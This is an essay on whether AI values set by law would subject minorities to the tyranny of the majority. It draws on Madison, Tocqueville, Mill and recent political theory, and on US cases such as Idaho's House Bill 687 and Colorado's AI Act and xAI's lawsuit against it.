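# Majority Tyranny as an Objection to AI Values Set by Law

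## What is the tyranny-of-the-majority objection to AI values set by law?

The tyranny of the majority is the wrongful use of majority power against the rights or basic interests of those who are outvoted. Political writers have worried about it since at least the eighteenth century, usually in connection with debts, taxes and religion. Some people now think that elected legislatures, rather than the companies that build AI systems, should decide how those systems handle contested questions. These are questions on which informed citizens disagree because their moral, religious or political commitments differ. The tyranny-of-the-majority objection is that a legislature would write the majority's outlook into tools that dissenting minorities also rely on.

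Idaho's *House Bill 687* (2026) is close to a real example of what the objection describes. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 56 votes to 11 in March 2026. The Senate then referred it to its State Affairs Committee, and the official record lists no later action. StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government* reports that the bill would let state agencies buy or use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only if the models follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The bill also has a long list of unwelcome ideas, including systemic racism, gender theory, "transgender ideology" and misgendering. The sponsor, John Shirts, had found diversity language on a state contractor's website and told a House committee that it "doesn't align with our values as a state".

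Shirts took much of his wording from an executive order that President Trump issued in July 2025. That order covers only what the federal government buys, and it calls for hesitation in regulating AI models in the private marketplace (Federal Register, 2025). The Idaho bill likewise covers only the government's own tools, so private citizens could still ask any chatbot anything.

Suppose a legislature dropped that restraint. States already require some professionals to make specific statements. A South Dakota informed-consent law requires physicians to give a woman seeking an abortion a written statement that the procedure will end the life of "a whole, separate, unique, living human being". A new statute might require every AI assistant sold in the state to give the same statement to any user who asks about abortion. A legislature with the opposite majority might require assistants to describe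 abortion as ordinary health care and to decline to call a fetus a person.

An outvoted user can complain that when she asks an AI system a private question, perhaps about her own pregnancy, her political opponents have settled in advance what she will hear. Losing the vote is not enough to support her complaint, since everybody loses votes. That somebody else chose the answer is also a weak objection, because before the statute a company chose it without asking her. And she remains free to say whatever she likes about abortion. If she can change the answer, the law has created only a majority-set default, a starting point fixed by a law with majority backing that applies unless the user changes it. She has a much stronger case if she cannot change it and every other assistant on the market must give the same reply.

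### How an AI system comes to have values

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and it absorbs attitudes from that writing that nobody individually chose. Developers then shape it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks and uses its scores as a reward, which moves the assistant towards the sort of answer the raters liked. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward signal defines what counts as good or bad for the system (Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). Developers also write principles for the assistant and train it on answers that a model has graded or revised using those principles. Finally, the developer or a business customer can place system instructions before the conversation,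 usually out of the user's sight. This text changes the assistant's behaviour without retraining.

Each of these methods requires someone to make moral choices, such as whom to hire as raters, what to tell them, or which principles to write. Gabriel concludes that a system could not avoid this problem by learning values from human behaviour, because someone must still decide whose behaviour counts and whether to exclude the manifestly unethical.

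A statute could apply at any of these points. It would most likely regulate the answers and let the developer produce them by the cheapest means, which might be just an extra system instruction for users in that state. A legislature can't avoid the choice by ordering neutrality. StateScoop cites seven academics from four American universities who judged political neutrality in AI models "theoretically and practically impossible", in part because moderate opinions are political positions too.

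### The case for letting legislatures decide

Legislated AI values are laws passed by an elected body that set how an AI system must judge, speak or refuse on questions where citizens disagree morally or politically. The argument for them starts from the fact that somebody has to choose an AI's values. At present companies mostly do, and voters cannot remove a company's managers.

Gabriel gives the main reasons for choosing AI values by vote. Voting is often thought to improve a group's decisions, and giving each person one vote treats citizens as equals. Majority rule respects people's autonomy because more of them live under rules they have endorsed. A vote also confers legitimacy because it shows that people have actually endorsed a set of principles, which binds them in a way that a good argument for the principles does not. Gabriel thinks weak AI systems may not need this endorsement,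 but systems making decisions on a national or international scale may.

AI companies' record of sharing power strengthens the democratic side's case. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said he spent much of his ten years there trying to build in outside oversight. Google announced an ethics board of nine independent members, with no legal power to block anything. It fell apart within a week, after a campaign against one conservative appointee led other members to step down. If a company cannot keep even an advisory board with one conservative member, companies seem unlikely to represent the public voluntarily.

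Gabriel's reasons have two limits. First, he has in mind a vote on an AI system's highest-level principles, a kind of constitution, and he offers it alongside other routes such as human rights. A legislature that dictates a sentence about abortion is doing something much more specific. Second, the argument from autonomy doesn't cover the voters who lose. A rule that passes by 51 to 49 still binds the nearly half of voters who rejected it. The objection is about these voters, especially those who lose every time.

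### The objection in four premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Majorities that have the power to legislate on how AI systems answer contested questions will use it, and the laws will favour their own side.
2. Some groups will lose these votes repeatedly, because the same people always outnumber them.
3. AI systems reach into private reasoning. People use them to work out what they think, so a law that fixes the answers bears on thought as well as conduct.
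4. The existing protections, such as constitutional rights, courts, a choice of products and differences between jurisdictions, are too weak to prevent the harm or undo it.

Therefore, AI values set by law would expose minorities to the tyranny of the majority, and legislatures should either leave contested questions alone or act on them only within strict limits.

Idaho gives the first premise some support, because a large majority voted for a bill that singles out one side's ideas in the name of neutrality. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out to StateScoop that demanding neutrality is hard to reconcile with naming particular viewpoints as unwelcome. So the premise can hold when a majority sincerely believes its own view is the unbiased one, even if the legislature doesn't openly proclaim a doctrine. But 56 votes for a purchasing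 rule are weak evidence about what legislators would impose on private users.

The objection depends mostly on its third premise. The first two alone describe ordinary politics. People who want much lower taxes may lose every budget vote of their lives, and few would call them victims of tyranny. The third premise is supposed to explain why losing this vote is a wrong, on the grounds that the law intervenes in how a person makes up her mind. That is partly an empirical claim about how heavily people rely on assistants and how much the answers change their views. Masley reports that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, which shows how widely chatbots are used but not how much they influence people.

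The second premise isn't necessary, because a single law could wrong a group even if that group wins the next election. Repeated defeat makes the wrong worse. The practical harm depends on the fourth premise, since even a thoroughly biased law may do little damage if a dissenter can switch assistants in a minute or a court will strike the statute down within weeks.

### Where the idea comes from

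James Madison defined the danger in *The Federalist 10*, published in a New York newspaper in November 1787 during the debate over ratifying the US Constitution. He described a faction as a number of citizens, "whether amounting to a majority or minority of the whole", united by a common passion or interest against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. A majority becomes a faction if it votes away the rights of a religious sect, for example, but not simply by winning a vote on where to build a road.

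Madison saw only two ways to remove the causes of faction. One was to abolish liberty, which he thought worse than the disease. The other was to give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impracticable, since fallible people who are free to reason will reach different conclusions. That left controlling the effects. When the faction is a minority, the majority can simply vote it down. When it is the majority, popular government hands it the means to sacrifice other people's rights. (Madison looked for the cure mainly in the size of the republic.)

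Madison's reasoning about bias applies fairly directly to AI. He wrote that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", yet legislators are parties to the disputes they decide. When they vote on a law about private debts, creditors oppose debtors, and the larger side can be expected to win. A law on what assistants must say about abortion has the same structure, but the motive differs. Although Madison listed zeal for opinions about religion and government among the causes of faction, he called unequal property the most common and durable one, and his worked examples are debts, tariffs and taxes. A majority of debtors gets money from a bad law, while a majority that scripts an AI system's moral answers gets, if the law works, more people who agree with it. That result is close to giving every citizen the same opinions, a remedy for faction that Madison dismissed as impracticable.

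His maxim also disqualifies more people than the objectors want, since company staff and judges have views on abortion too. If nobody with a stake in a moral dispute may settle it, nobody is left to settle it, even though the assistant still has to say something.

In *Democracy in America* (first volume, 1835), Tocqueville asked why anyone who would refuse absolute power to one man should grant it to many, since people do not change character by joining together. He then considered where a wronged American might seek redress, and found the majority in each place. In his account, the majority makes up public opinion, the legislature represents it, and the executive serves it. The jury is the majority hearing cases, and in some states the majority also elects the judges. The objection's fourth premise comes from this passage. Tocqueville said that the United States had no sure barrier against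 tyranny, though he did not claim that tyrannical abuses were frequent there. He also distinguished tyranny from arbitrary power, because a majority can tyrannise through the law. A statute on AI answers could therefore be properly enacted and still be tyrannical.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued against the idea that a people cannot oppress itself. He wrote that so-called self-government is the government "of each by all the rest", and that the will of the people means in practice the will of its most numerous or most active part. The most active part can be a small group that gets a rule about chatbots through a legislature while most voters pay no attention. Mill and Tocqueville also warned that prevailing opinion puts pressure on what people think as well as what they do. Mill called this social tyranny, and the third premise is based on that warning.

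### Masley's two kinds of democracy

Masley's essay applies these ideas to AI. He mainly criticizes the general call for chatbots to represent the public, rather than any particular statute. Pluralist democracy, in his terms, gives people with very different beliefs control and veto points over how they are governed, without letting any of them force the rest to live by one contested vision of the good life. Homogenizing democracy instead tries to discover the true values, assumes that the majority openly or secretly holds them, and organises society around them. Masley accepts some regulation of AI. He thinks the public has a right to intervene over dangerous weapons and the concentration of power, so his objection covers only the contested questions.

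He illustrates it with a town where 80% of the people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, and where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. Most of the town believes the mosque would serve a false religion that sends people to hell, so the vote will probably go against it. Local control over local resources, a rule that sounded harmless, would then leave a minority without its own place of worship.

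The example is open to doubt as a prediction, because plenty of Catholics would vote for a neighbour's right to a mosque. Masley himself observes that governing norms keep the Christian majority in the United States from forcing anyone into church, which counts against the fourth premise. But the example does show that the trouble lies in how much the town puts to a vote. The mosque belongs to the minority, so its closest parallel in AI is an assistant that a religious community has built for itself, rather than the mainstream chatbot that everybody shares. People seldom discuss this case, but a statute covering every assistant in the state would apply to the community's assistant too. Masley prefers that communities with radically different outlooks have powerful models of their own.

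He also claims that current models would become "way more conservative" if people voted on their values, but his evidence is uneven. He cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and concedes that some respondents may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson. He expects a model that matched the median American to be unsure about evolution. He also quotes an interview in which Suleyman says that 40 per cent of Americans think trans rights are moving too quickly, 30 per cent want abortion made illegal, and thirty-odd per cent oppose gay marriage. None of these figures reaches half, so a national majority vote would not necessarily give a model any of these positions, although a vote in a single conservative state might.

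The claim also fits poorly with the worry about minorities. Masley is happy for AI models to depart from common opinions that he considers wrong, and he fears that more representative models would be "more wrong or hateful". His argument is about the quality of the answers, and it would apply even if no minority suffered. A conservative who accepted his account of public opinion could reply that people like her are the majority, and that the companies have overruled them without a vote.

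## What have elected legislatures actually required of AI systems?

American legislatures already pass laws about AI, and most of the recent ones do not address contested questions. This record bears on Masley's worry about what voters would do to chatbots if given the chance.

The laws come in three kinds. Harm rules forbid a particular injury, such as a fake nude picture of a real person. Process rules require companies to disclose, test, keep records or let a human reconsider a decision, but leave the system's conclusions open. Legislated AI values settle a contested question. Only this third kind directly does what the objection describes, though a single statute can mix all three.

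Minnesota's House File 1606 is a clear harm rule that bans AI "nudification", the generation of a realistic image of someone's intimate parts that the original picture did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the ban on free speech grounds, but a federal judge refused to block it in September 2026. The judge wrote that the state enacted the ban "democratically and nearly unanimously" and that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge based the refusal mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so the free speech question is still open. xAI has appealed.

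The ban passed almost unanimously, so it is hard to find an outvoted group that it oppresses. A near-unanimous legislature could still oppress a small, unpopular sect, but making fake nudes of strangers is hardly part of anyone's moral or religious outlook.

Rules against AI harms are harder to defend in court when the harm is political. California restricted AI-generated election content, but a federal court struck down the statute because the First Amendment protects political speech, including satire. The free speech group FIRE describes the case in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation*.

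California also has a process rule, a law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI challenged that law too, but lost its first attempt in March 2026 because it had not shown that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, California's regulators will add rules for businesses that let software decide about loans, jobs and similar matters. These businesses must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). The rules reflect a moral belief that people deserve this treatment, but a business can comply and still reach any lawful conclusion about the applicant.

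### What the chatbot bills contain

By 18 March 2026, legislators in 34 states had introduced 98 bills specifically about chatbots, and members of Congress had made three more proposals. Gluck and Fryc (2026) give this count in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. They analyse the provisions of ten live bills that had passed at least one chamber and six laws already in force or signed.

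All ten live bills require chatbots to give users regular notices, for example that they are talking to a machine or that they should take a break. Nine set a three-hour interval, eight of those for minors, and Maryland's sets an hourly one. The other provisions that Gluck and Fryc track include:

- age checks, parental controls and bans on certain content for minors
- procedures for responding when a user mentions self-harm
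- limits on designs that foster emotional attachment or keep people talking
- limits on advertising, data sharing and unlicensed medical, legal or financial advice
- reports to the state attorney general

These bills set harm rules and process rules. Republicans sponsored the ones in Arizona, Georgia and Maryland, and Democrats sponsored the ones in California and Hawaii. Two parties with very different moral outlooks have proposed much the same rules for chatbots, which counts against the objection's first premise, at least in this area.

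None of the tracker's categories covers viewpoint or political neutrality, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that legislatures have not addressed the subject. Most of the 98 bills had not passed a chamber, and Gluck and Fryc do not break those down. They also leave out bills that affect chatbots only indirectly. Idaho's only entry is Senate Bill 1297, a chatbot bill. The tracker does not include House Bill 687, the state's purchasing bill, which is the bill that comes closest to legislating AI values.

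Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers more kinds of AI bill but only five states: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. By August, it listed four enacted measures. Illinois and New York had passed safety and transparency requirements for AI developers, and Virginia had passed a measure on organisations that would verify AI systems independently. The failed bills mostly concern disclosure, pricing, fake images and discrimination.

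One failed New York bill would have gone further by creating a state AI ethics commission and prohibiting businesses from using AI for, among other things, the "promotion of disinformation". Somebody would have had to decide which disputed claims were disinformation, and a commission backed by a political majority could easily have decided in that majority's favour. A rule that sounds like protection from harm can therefore let officials settle contested questions later, without the legislature voting on the answers.

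The law firm Steptoe says it chose its topics selectively. Both trackers also cover only the United States, so they provide no evidence about whether other democracies prescribe AI answers on religion, morals or national identity.

### Moral content in child-protection rules

The content bans for minors often cover sexually explicit material and material that promotes self-harm or violence. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to encourage a child's suicide, but "sexually explicit" is a more difficult phrase, and how a law defines it matters more than the heading a tracker files the law under. A fifteen-year-old might ask a chatbot about contraception, or whether it is normal to be gay. A narrow definition allows a frank answer. If the definition is broad or the attorney general is zealous, the company may decide that refusing is safer, and the law has then in effect taken a side between religious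 conservatives and liberals.

Parental controls work differently, because they let each family choose. A devout household and the secular household next door can pick different settings without winning a vote. This protects parents who hold minority beliefs from the majority, but it doesn't protect a teenager who disagrees with her parents.

Some bills also restrict chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, keep secrets with the user or simulate loneliness. These restrictions reflect a view about which relationships are good for people, and a lonely adult might reasonably reject it. FIRE objects to proposals that would forbid developers to train chatbots to give "emotional support", calling them "a direct and amorphous regulation on the tone and content" of answers. FIRE campaigns against most regulation of this sort and does not name the bills it means, but it is right that a rule about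 tone regulates speech. A majority that disapproves of people confiding in machines would be imposing a moral judgement on those who do. But that judgement does not obviously belong to one party or creed, so the worry about persistent minorities does not apply neatly to these bills.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

xAI has accused Colorado of doing just what the objection fears. The law in dispute is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect. It would have governed "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. The decisions on its list concern education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

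The act would have required developers of these systems, and the businesses that deploy them, to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, religion, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected trait.

Most of the remaining duties were process rules. Developers would have had to document a system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. If a system contributed to a refused mortgage, the lender would have had to give the applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. A company that followed the rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

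Among the act's supporters, the privacy group EPIC described it in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as regulating important decisions about access to jobs, health care, education and housing. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports emphasised the rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*. On this account, the legislature was using its power on behalf of minorities. A Muslim applicant whom a biased hiring tool keeps rejecting is worse off than a software company that has to test the tool, and the act listed religion as a protected trait.

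The act also left most chatbot conversation unregulated. It excluded technology that answers questions in ordinary language, as long as its use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content and nobody used it for a consequential decision. The use-policy condition probably had little force, because a chatbot that plays no substantial part in a consequential decision falls outside the definition of "high-risk" anyway. The condition could still look like an indirect way to regulate opinions, because the act does not define "harmful".

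### xAI's complaint and the diversity exemption

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the company filed in federal court on 9 April, describes the act as an effort "to embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague to follow and denied equal protection of the laws. It said the law covered Grok because recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents.

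xAI's main evidence was an exemption in Colorado's act, which did not count it as algorithmic discrimination to use a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was promoting the kind of discrimination it liked while banning the rest. It said developers would have to tell the two apart and alter their products to match, and so adopt the state's opinions on racial justice.

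xAI has a point about the exemption's moral content. Citizens disagree deeply about whether it is fair to treat people differently in order to repair past injustice, and the act took a side. But the exemption is narrower than the company makes it sound. In summarising it, xAI quotes the words about diversity and historical discrimination and leaves out the words about expanding a pool. An employer that used AI to bring a job advertisement to more women could have relied on the exemption. An employer that used AI to prefer women among the people who applied would have had a much weaker claim to it.

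The exemption also permits such efforts without requiring them. A developer who thought they were all wrong could have ignored the exemption without breaking the law. So the exemption alone does not show that Colorado would have forced Grok to say anything.

The federal government had a better argument. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law. It claimed that the exemption authorised discrimination, and that the act compelled discrimination by making companies answerable for unequal results as well as unequal treatment (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

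A lender's model might never see an applicant's race but rely on postcodes, and so turn down black applicants more often. The Colorado act would have required the lender to look for this pattern and take care to prevent it where it was unlawful. The Justice Department argued that companies would respond by adjusting their systems until results were equal across groups, which would mean treating individuals by race. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

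Colorado could answer that the act covered only *unlawful* differences in impact, a standard borrowed from existing discrimination law. The department replied that companies would have to act before any court had found anything unlawful, and that cautious companies would overcorrect. Both positions are reasonable, but nobody can check the department's prediction because no company ever operated under the law.

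Even if the Justice Department was right, the Colorado dispute was about how to allocate jobs and loans. The act did not prescribe what Grok should tell a user who asks whether affirmative action is just. The objection's third premise is about people's private reasoning, which has little to do with a lender's credit model. A rule on who gets a mortgage may be unfair, but legislatures have made such rules for decades without AI.

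xAI's complaint also contains a warning that applies to its own business. It says that "whoever owns or aligns the dominant models can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". xAI owns and aligns Grok. Anyone who accepts the warning has grounds to fear a legislature's influence on AI systems, but also grounds to fear leaving that influence with companies.

### How Colorado gave up the law

On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, put the case on hold. He was granting a request both parties had agreed on and did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though some accounts describe the order as a court blocking the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, the order bars the attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing the act, or any replacement from the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's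 request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final implementing rules.

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It removes the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the yearly impact assessments. The diversity exemption was an exception to that duty, so it no longer has a purpose. *Colorado AI law in flux*, a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm McDermott, concludes that the new one is purely about notice and disclosure. From 1 January 2027, businesses must say when they use automated technology in a consequential decision. A person who gets a bad outcome can ask for an explanation, a correction of false data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

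Colorado's new act voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the other company's own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami are therefore not quite right to write, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, that the act avoids any mention of discrimination. Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg Law in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) that she expected the rewrite to specify who is liable under Colorado's existing civil rights law when AI contributes to discrimination. So Colorado dropped the special duty to prevent discrimination by AI, but discrimination itself remains illegal.

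Colorado's own leaders had doubts about its 2024 AI act long before the lawsuit and federal opposition, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami think probably prompted the state to act. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the act, and Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025, the month in which legislators postponed its start to June 2026. Polis convened a working group that autumn. In December 2025, an executive order singled out the Colorado law and directed the Justice Department to create a task force against state AI laws. In March 2026, before xAI sued, Polis released a proposal to drop the bias audits. The lawsuit therefore cannot have started the rewrite, though it may have hurried the legislature along.

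This history bears on the objection's fourth premise, that existing protections are too weak. Opponents of Colorado's law defeated most of it before it applied to anyone, through ordinary politics and without a court ruling. But they had unusually powerful allies in the technology industry, the governor and eventually the federal government. A small religious community that objected to what a statute made chatbots say could not count on such allies.

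As of 16 November 2026, the court's docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling. Colorado had published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules will also implement a separate Colorado act on chatbot safety. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January. xAI's 28 days start when the state adopts the final rules. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act too, but EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the original claims moot. In that case, no court will decide whether Colorado tried to embed its views in AI.

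## When does being outvoted become tyranny?

Being outvoted becomes tyranny only if the losers are also wronged. Some theorists think the wrong lies in what the law does to the losers. Others think it is already wrong for the same people to lose every time.

### The people who lost and the people the law is about

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of minority. The decisional minority is the people who voted for the losing side, and the topical minority is the people whose rights or interests the decision is about. If a referendum rejects gay marriage, a straight person who voted for gay marriage belongs only to the decisional minority, while a gay person who voted for it belongs to both.

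Waldron, who argues against letting courts overrule legislatures on rights, thinks people should reserve the charge of majority tyranny mainly for cases where the two minorities coincide. His example is white legislators who vote for white privilege while black legislators lose the struggle for equal rights. Even a member of the topical minority has to show that the majority got her rights wrong, because minorities can also be mistaken about their rights. If a law gives her interests their proper weight, losing the vote does not in itself injure her.

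Waldron sees no such alignment on abortion. Many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them, and each side accuses the other of tyranny, one on behalf of women and the other on behalf of fetuses. If the people affected by the imagined statute, which makes every AI assistant tell users that an abortion ends a human life, are pregnant women who ask for advice, some of them voted for it. A woman who voted against it can't establish tyranny just by showing that she was outvoted.

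A different rule might require assistants to say that refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds is irrational. That rule is most obviously about Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse transfusions, and presumably nearly all of them would oppose it. The minority that is outvoted is also the minority the rule is about, so the remaining question is whether the rule denies the Witnesses something they have a right to.

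The objector might reply that any law on AI answers is about the people who disagree with those answers, since their opinions are the ones it might change. On that view, the outvoted are always the topical minority when a legislature sets AI values, and Waldron's distinction is useless here. But the same reasoning would make opponents of a tax the topical minority of every tax law. Members of the majority also use assistants and have the same interest in thinking for themselves. To escape Waldron's argument, the outvoted user has to name some interest of her own besides getting the answer she prefers.

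Waldron's conclusions also depend on elections working reasonably well and on most citizens caring about other people's rights. He accepts that his argument fails where prejudice cuts a group off from everyone else, and that such a group may need special protection. He doesn't think every group that keeps losing is entitled to that protection, and gives Bolsheviks in the United States as an example of one that isn't. He also warns against treating strong religious or ethical convictions as prejudice. A majority that requires the abortion statement may be sincerely trying to protect the unborn.

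### Losing every time

The philosopher Thomas Christiano is more troubled by repeated defeat. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he describes a persistent minority as a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way in votes. This usually happens where a society is split into blocs that want very different things and the larger bloc can win without compromising.

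Christiano argues that because citizens disagree about justice, they can't all see a particular law as treating them as equals, but they can all see that they have an equal say in making it. This visible equality, which he calls public equality, gives a democratic law its authority over people who voted against it. He thinks each person needs a say to correct for other people's biases, to feel at home in the world, and to have others affirm her as an equal. Members of a persistent minority can vote but can't affect the law, so on his account these interests suffer much as they would if the group had no vote, and the majority loses its authority, at least over that minority.

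Christiano treats persistent minority status as an undercutting limit on democratic authority, meaning that it removes the duty to obey. A citizen might otherwise have a duty to obey an unjust law because the value of democratic decision-making outweighs the injustice. But that duty comes from equality, which a persistent minority lacks.

A minority can keep losing votes even when the majority means well. The majority may try hard to treat the minority properly, but the two groups never agree on what proper treatment is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, Christiano therefore distinguishes persistent minorities from majority tyranny, though he says that belonging to a persistent minority can be highly oppressive.

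The interest in correcting other people's biases applies directly to AI answers. When legislators mistake their own assumptions for neutrality, as Idaho's may have done, the people who don't share those assumptions are the most likely to notice. If those people never influence the wording, the mistakes will stay in the law.

Christiano proposes giving the group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. For AI, that might mean exempting a community's own assistant from the law or letting the community's representatives comment on a draft before the vote. He is wary of going further because, if a majority might violate a minority's rights, he finds it hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably help.

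The argument may protect too many groups. Committed libertarians could lose nearly every vote for decades, yet few people think a democracy owes them partial autonomy. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh tries to exclude such cases in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021). He defines persistent minorities by a shared position in a social structure, such as language, ethnicity, race, class or geography, that leads their members to want similar things. Libertarians and Bolsheviks share opinions rather than a social position, so he thinks equality doesn't require compensating them.

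The line between social position and conviction is hard to apply to AI rules, because contested questions divide people by conviction, and some groups that share convictions, such as close-knit religious communities, also share a social position. If the Amish and scattered secular opponents of abortion lost the same vote on an AI rule, the Amish would probably qualify for Abizadeh's protection and the secular opponents probably would not.

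### Whether numbers give each voter more power

Abizadeh also argues that a person is more powerful when many others are disposed to vote as she does, even if she has no influence over them. Equal votes can therefore leave members of a persistent minority with less power than everyone else, so political equality may require departures from majority rule, such as federalism.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this claim with an extreme case. A society has 2,000,001 white voters, who always vote for white supremacy, and 1,000,000 black voters, who always vote against it. White supremacy wins despite any one black voter's opposition, and it would still win if one white voter switched sides, so an individual white voter has almost exactly the same power as an individual black voter.

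To avoid this result, Abizadeh would have to assume that if one white voter had opposed white supremacy, the others would have opposed it too, because whatever changed his mind would have changed theirs. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to the case of a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. They add that the same assumption would make Bolsheviks less powerful, so Abizadeh could not easily leave them out.

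This criticism seems right about individual power. But Ingham and Kolodny still think each black voter in their example intuitively has an objection, and they list other possible grounds for it, including that white supremacy oppresses black people and that white voters as a group always decide the outcome. Either could be the real complaint, and Christiano's argument does not need Abizadeh's measure of power.

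A blog essay, *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), makes a more basic objection. It argues that democracy promises only self-government, equal protection and political rights, not that every group will succeed equally often. On this view, a persistent minority may have a good complaint about unfairness or cruelty, but should not call the outcome undemocratic. This is partly a dispute about the word "undemocratic". A law that wrongs people does so whether or not it counts as democratic, and the essay accepts that democracies can be cruel to minorities.

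### Ten rules and a hundred citizens

How often the same people would lose depends on whether people who agree on one issue also tend to agree on others. Suppose 100 citizens vote on ten yes-or-no rules for AI answers about issues such as abortion, assisted dying and immigration, and every vote splits 60 to 40. Each vote has 40 losers, so there are 400 individual defeats in total, however they are spread among the citizens.

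If the same 60 people always win, the other 40 lose all ten votes. If the splits are instead independent, so that a citizen's side on one rule doesn't predict her side on the next, she loses four votes on average. Her chance of losing all ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 9,500, and her chance of losing six or more is about 17%. About one citizen in 165 would win all ten.

Real electorates fall somewhere between these patterns. In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), Nicholas Miller uses a number, *r*, to measure how far opinions on two rules go together. When each rule passes 60 to 40, the share of citizens who lose both votes is 0.4 × 0.4 + *r*. If the splits are independent, *r* is zero and 16% lose both. If the same people lose each time, *r* is 0.24 and 40% lose both. If everybody who loses one vote wins the other, *r* is −0.16 and nobody loses both.

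When different issues divide people differently, losers can also bargain. For example, three equal blocs of Catholics, hunters and secular city-dwellers might vote on two rules. The first would require assistants to present assisted dying as a reasonable choice, and the second would require them to call hunting cruel. The city-dwellers want both rules. The Catholics oppose the first and the hunters oppose the second. Each of these two blocs mildly favours the other rule but cares much more about defeating the one it opposes.

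Each rule would pass by two to one in a separate vote. But the Catholics and hunters together have a majority, so they can agree to reject both. Miller calls such an alliance a coalition of minorities. The city-dwellers could break it up by offering the hunters a better deal, in which the assisted-dying rule passes and the hunting rule doesn't.

Miller (1983) had earlier argued, in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, that this sort of insecurity has a benefit. Pluralists, political theorists who value a society of many overlapping groups, credit certain patterns of opinion with keeping democracies stable. Miller pointed out that essentially the same patterns make majority decisions unstable. Losers who may belong to the next winning coalition have a reason to keep taking part in politics, and winners who may soon lose have a reason for restraint, but neither reason applies if the same 60 people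 always win.

### Which pattern AI rules would follow

Whether votes on AI rules would divide citizens into the same two camps each time depends on the kind of rule. Republicans and Democrats have sponsored very similar chatbot safety bills, so votes on those bills probably wouldn't. But most of those bills don't address contested questions such as abortion, gender identity or immigration, on which an American's party or religion predicts her opinions fairly well. The best evidence would be a survey of the same people's opinions on many possible AI rules, but none seems to exist.

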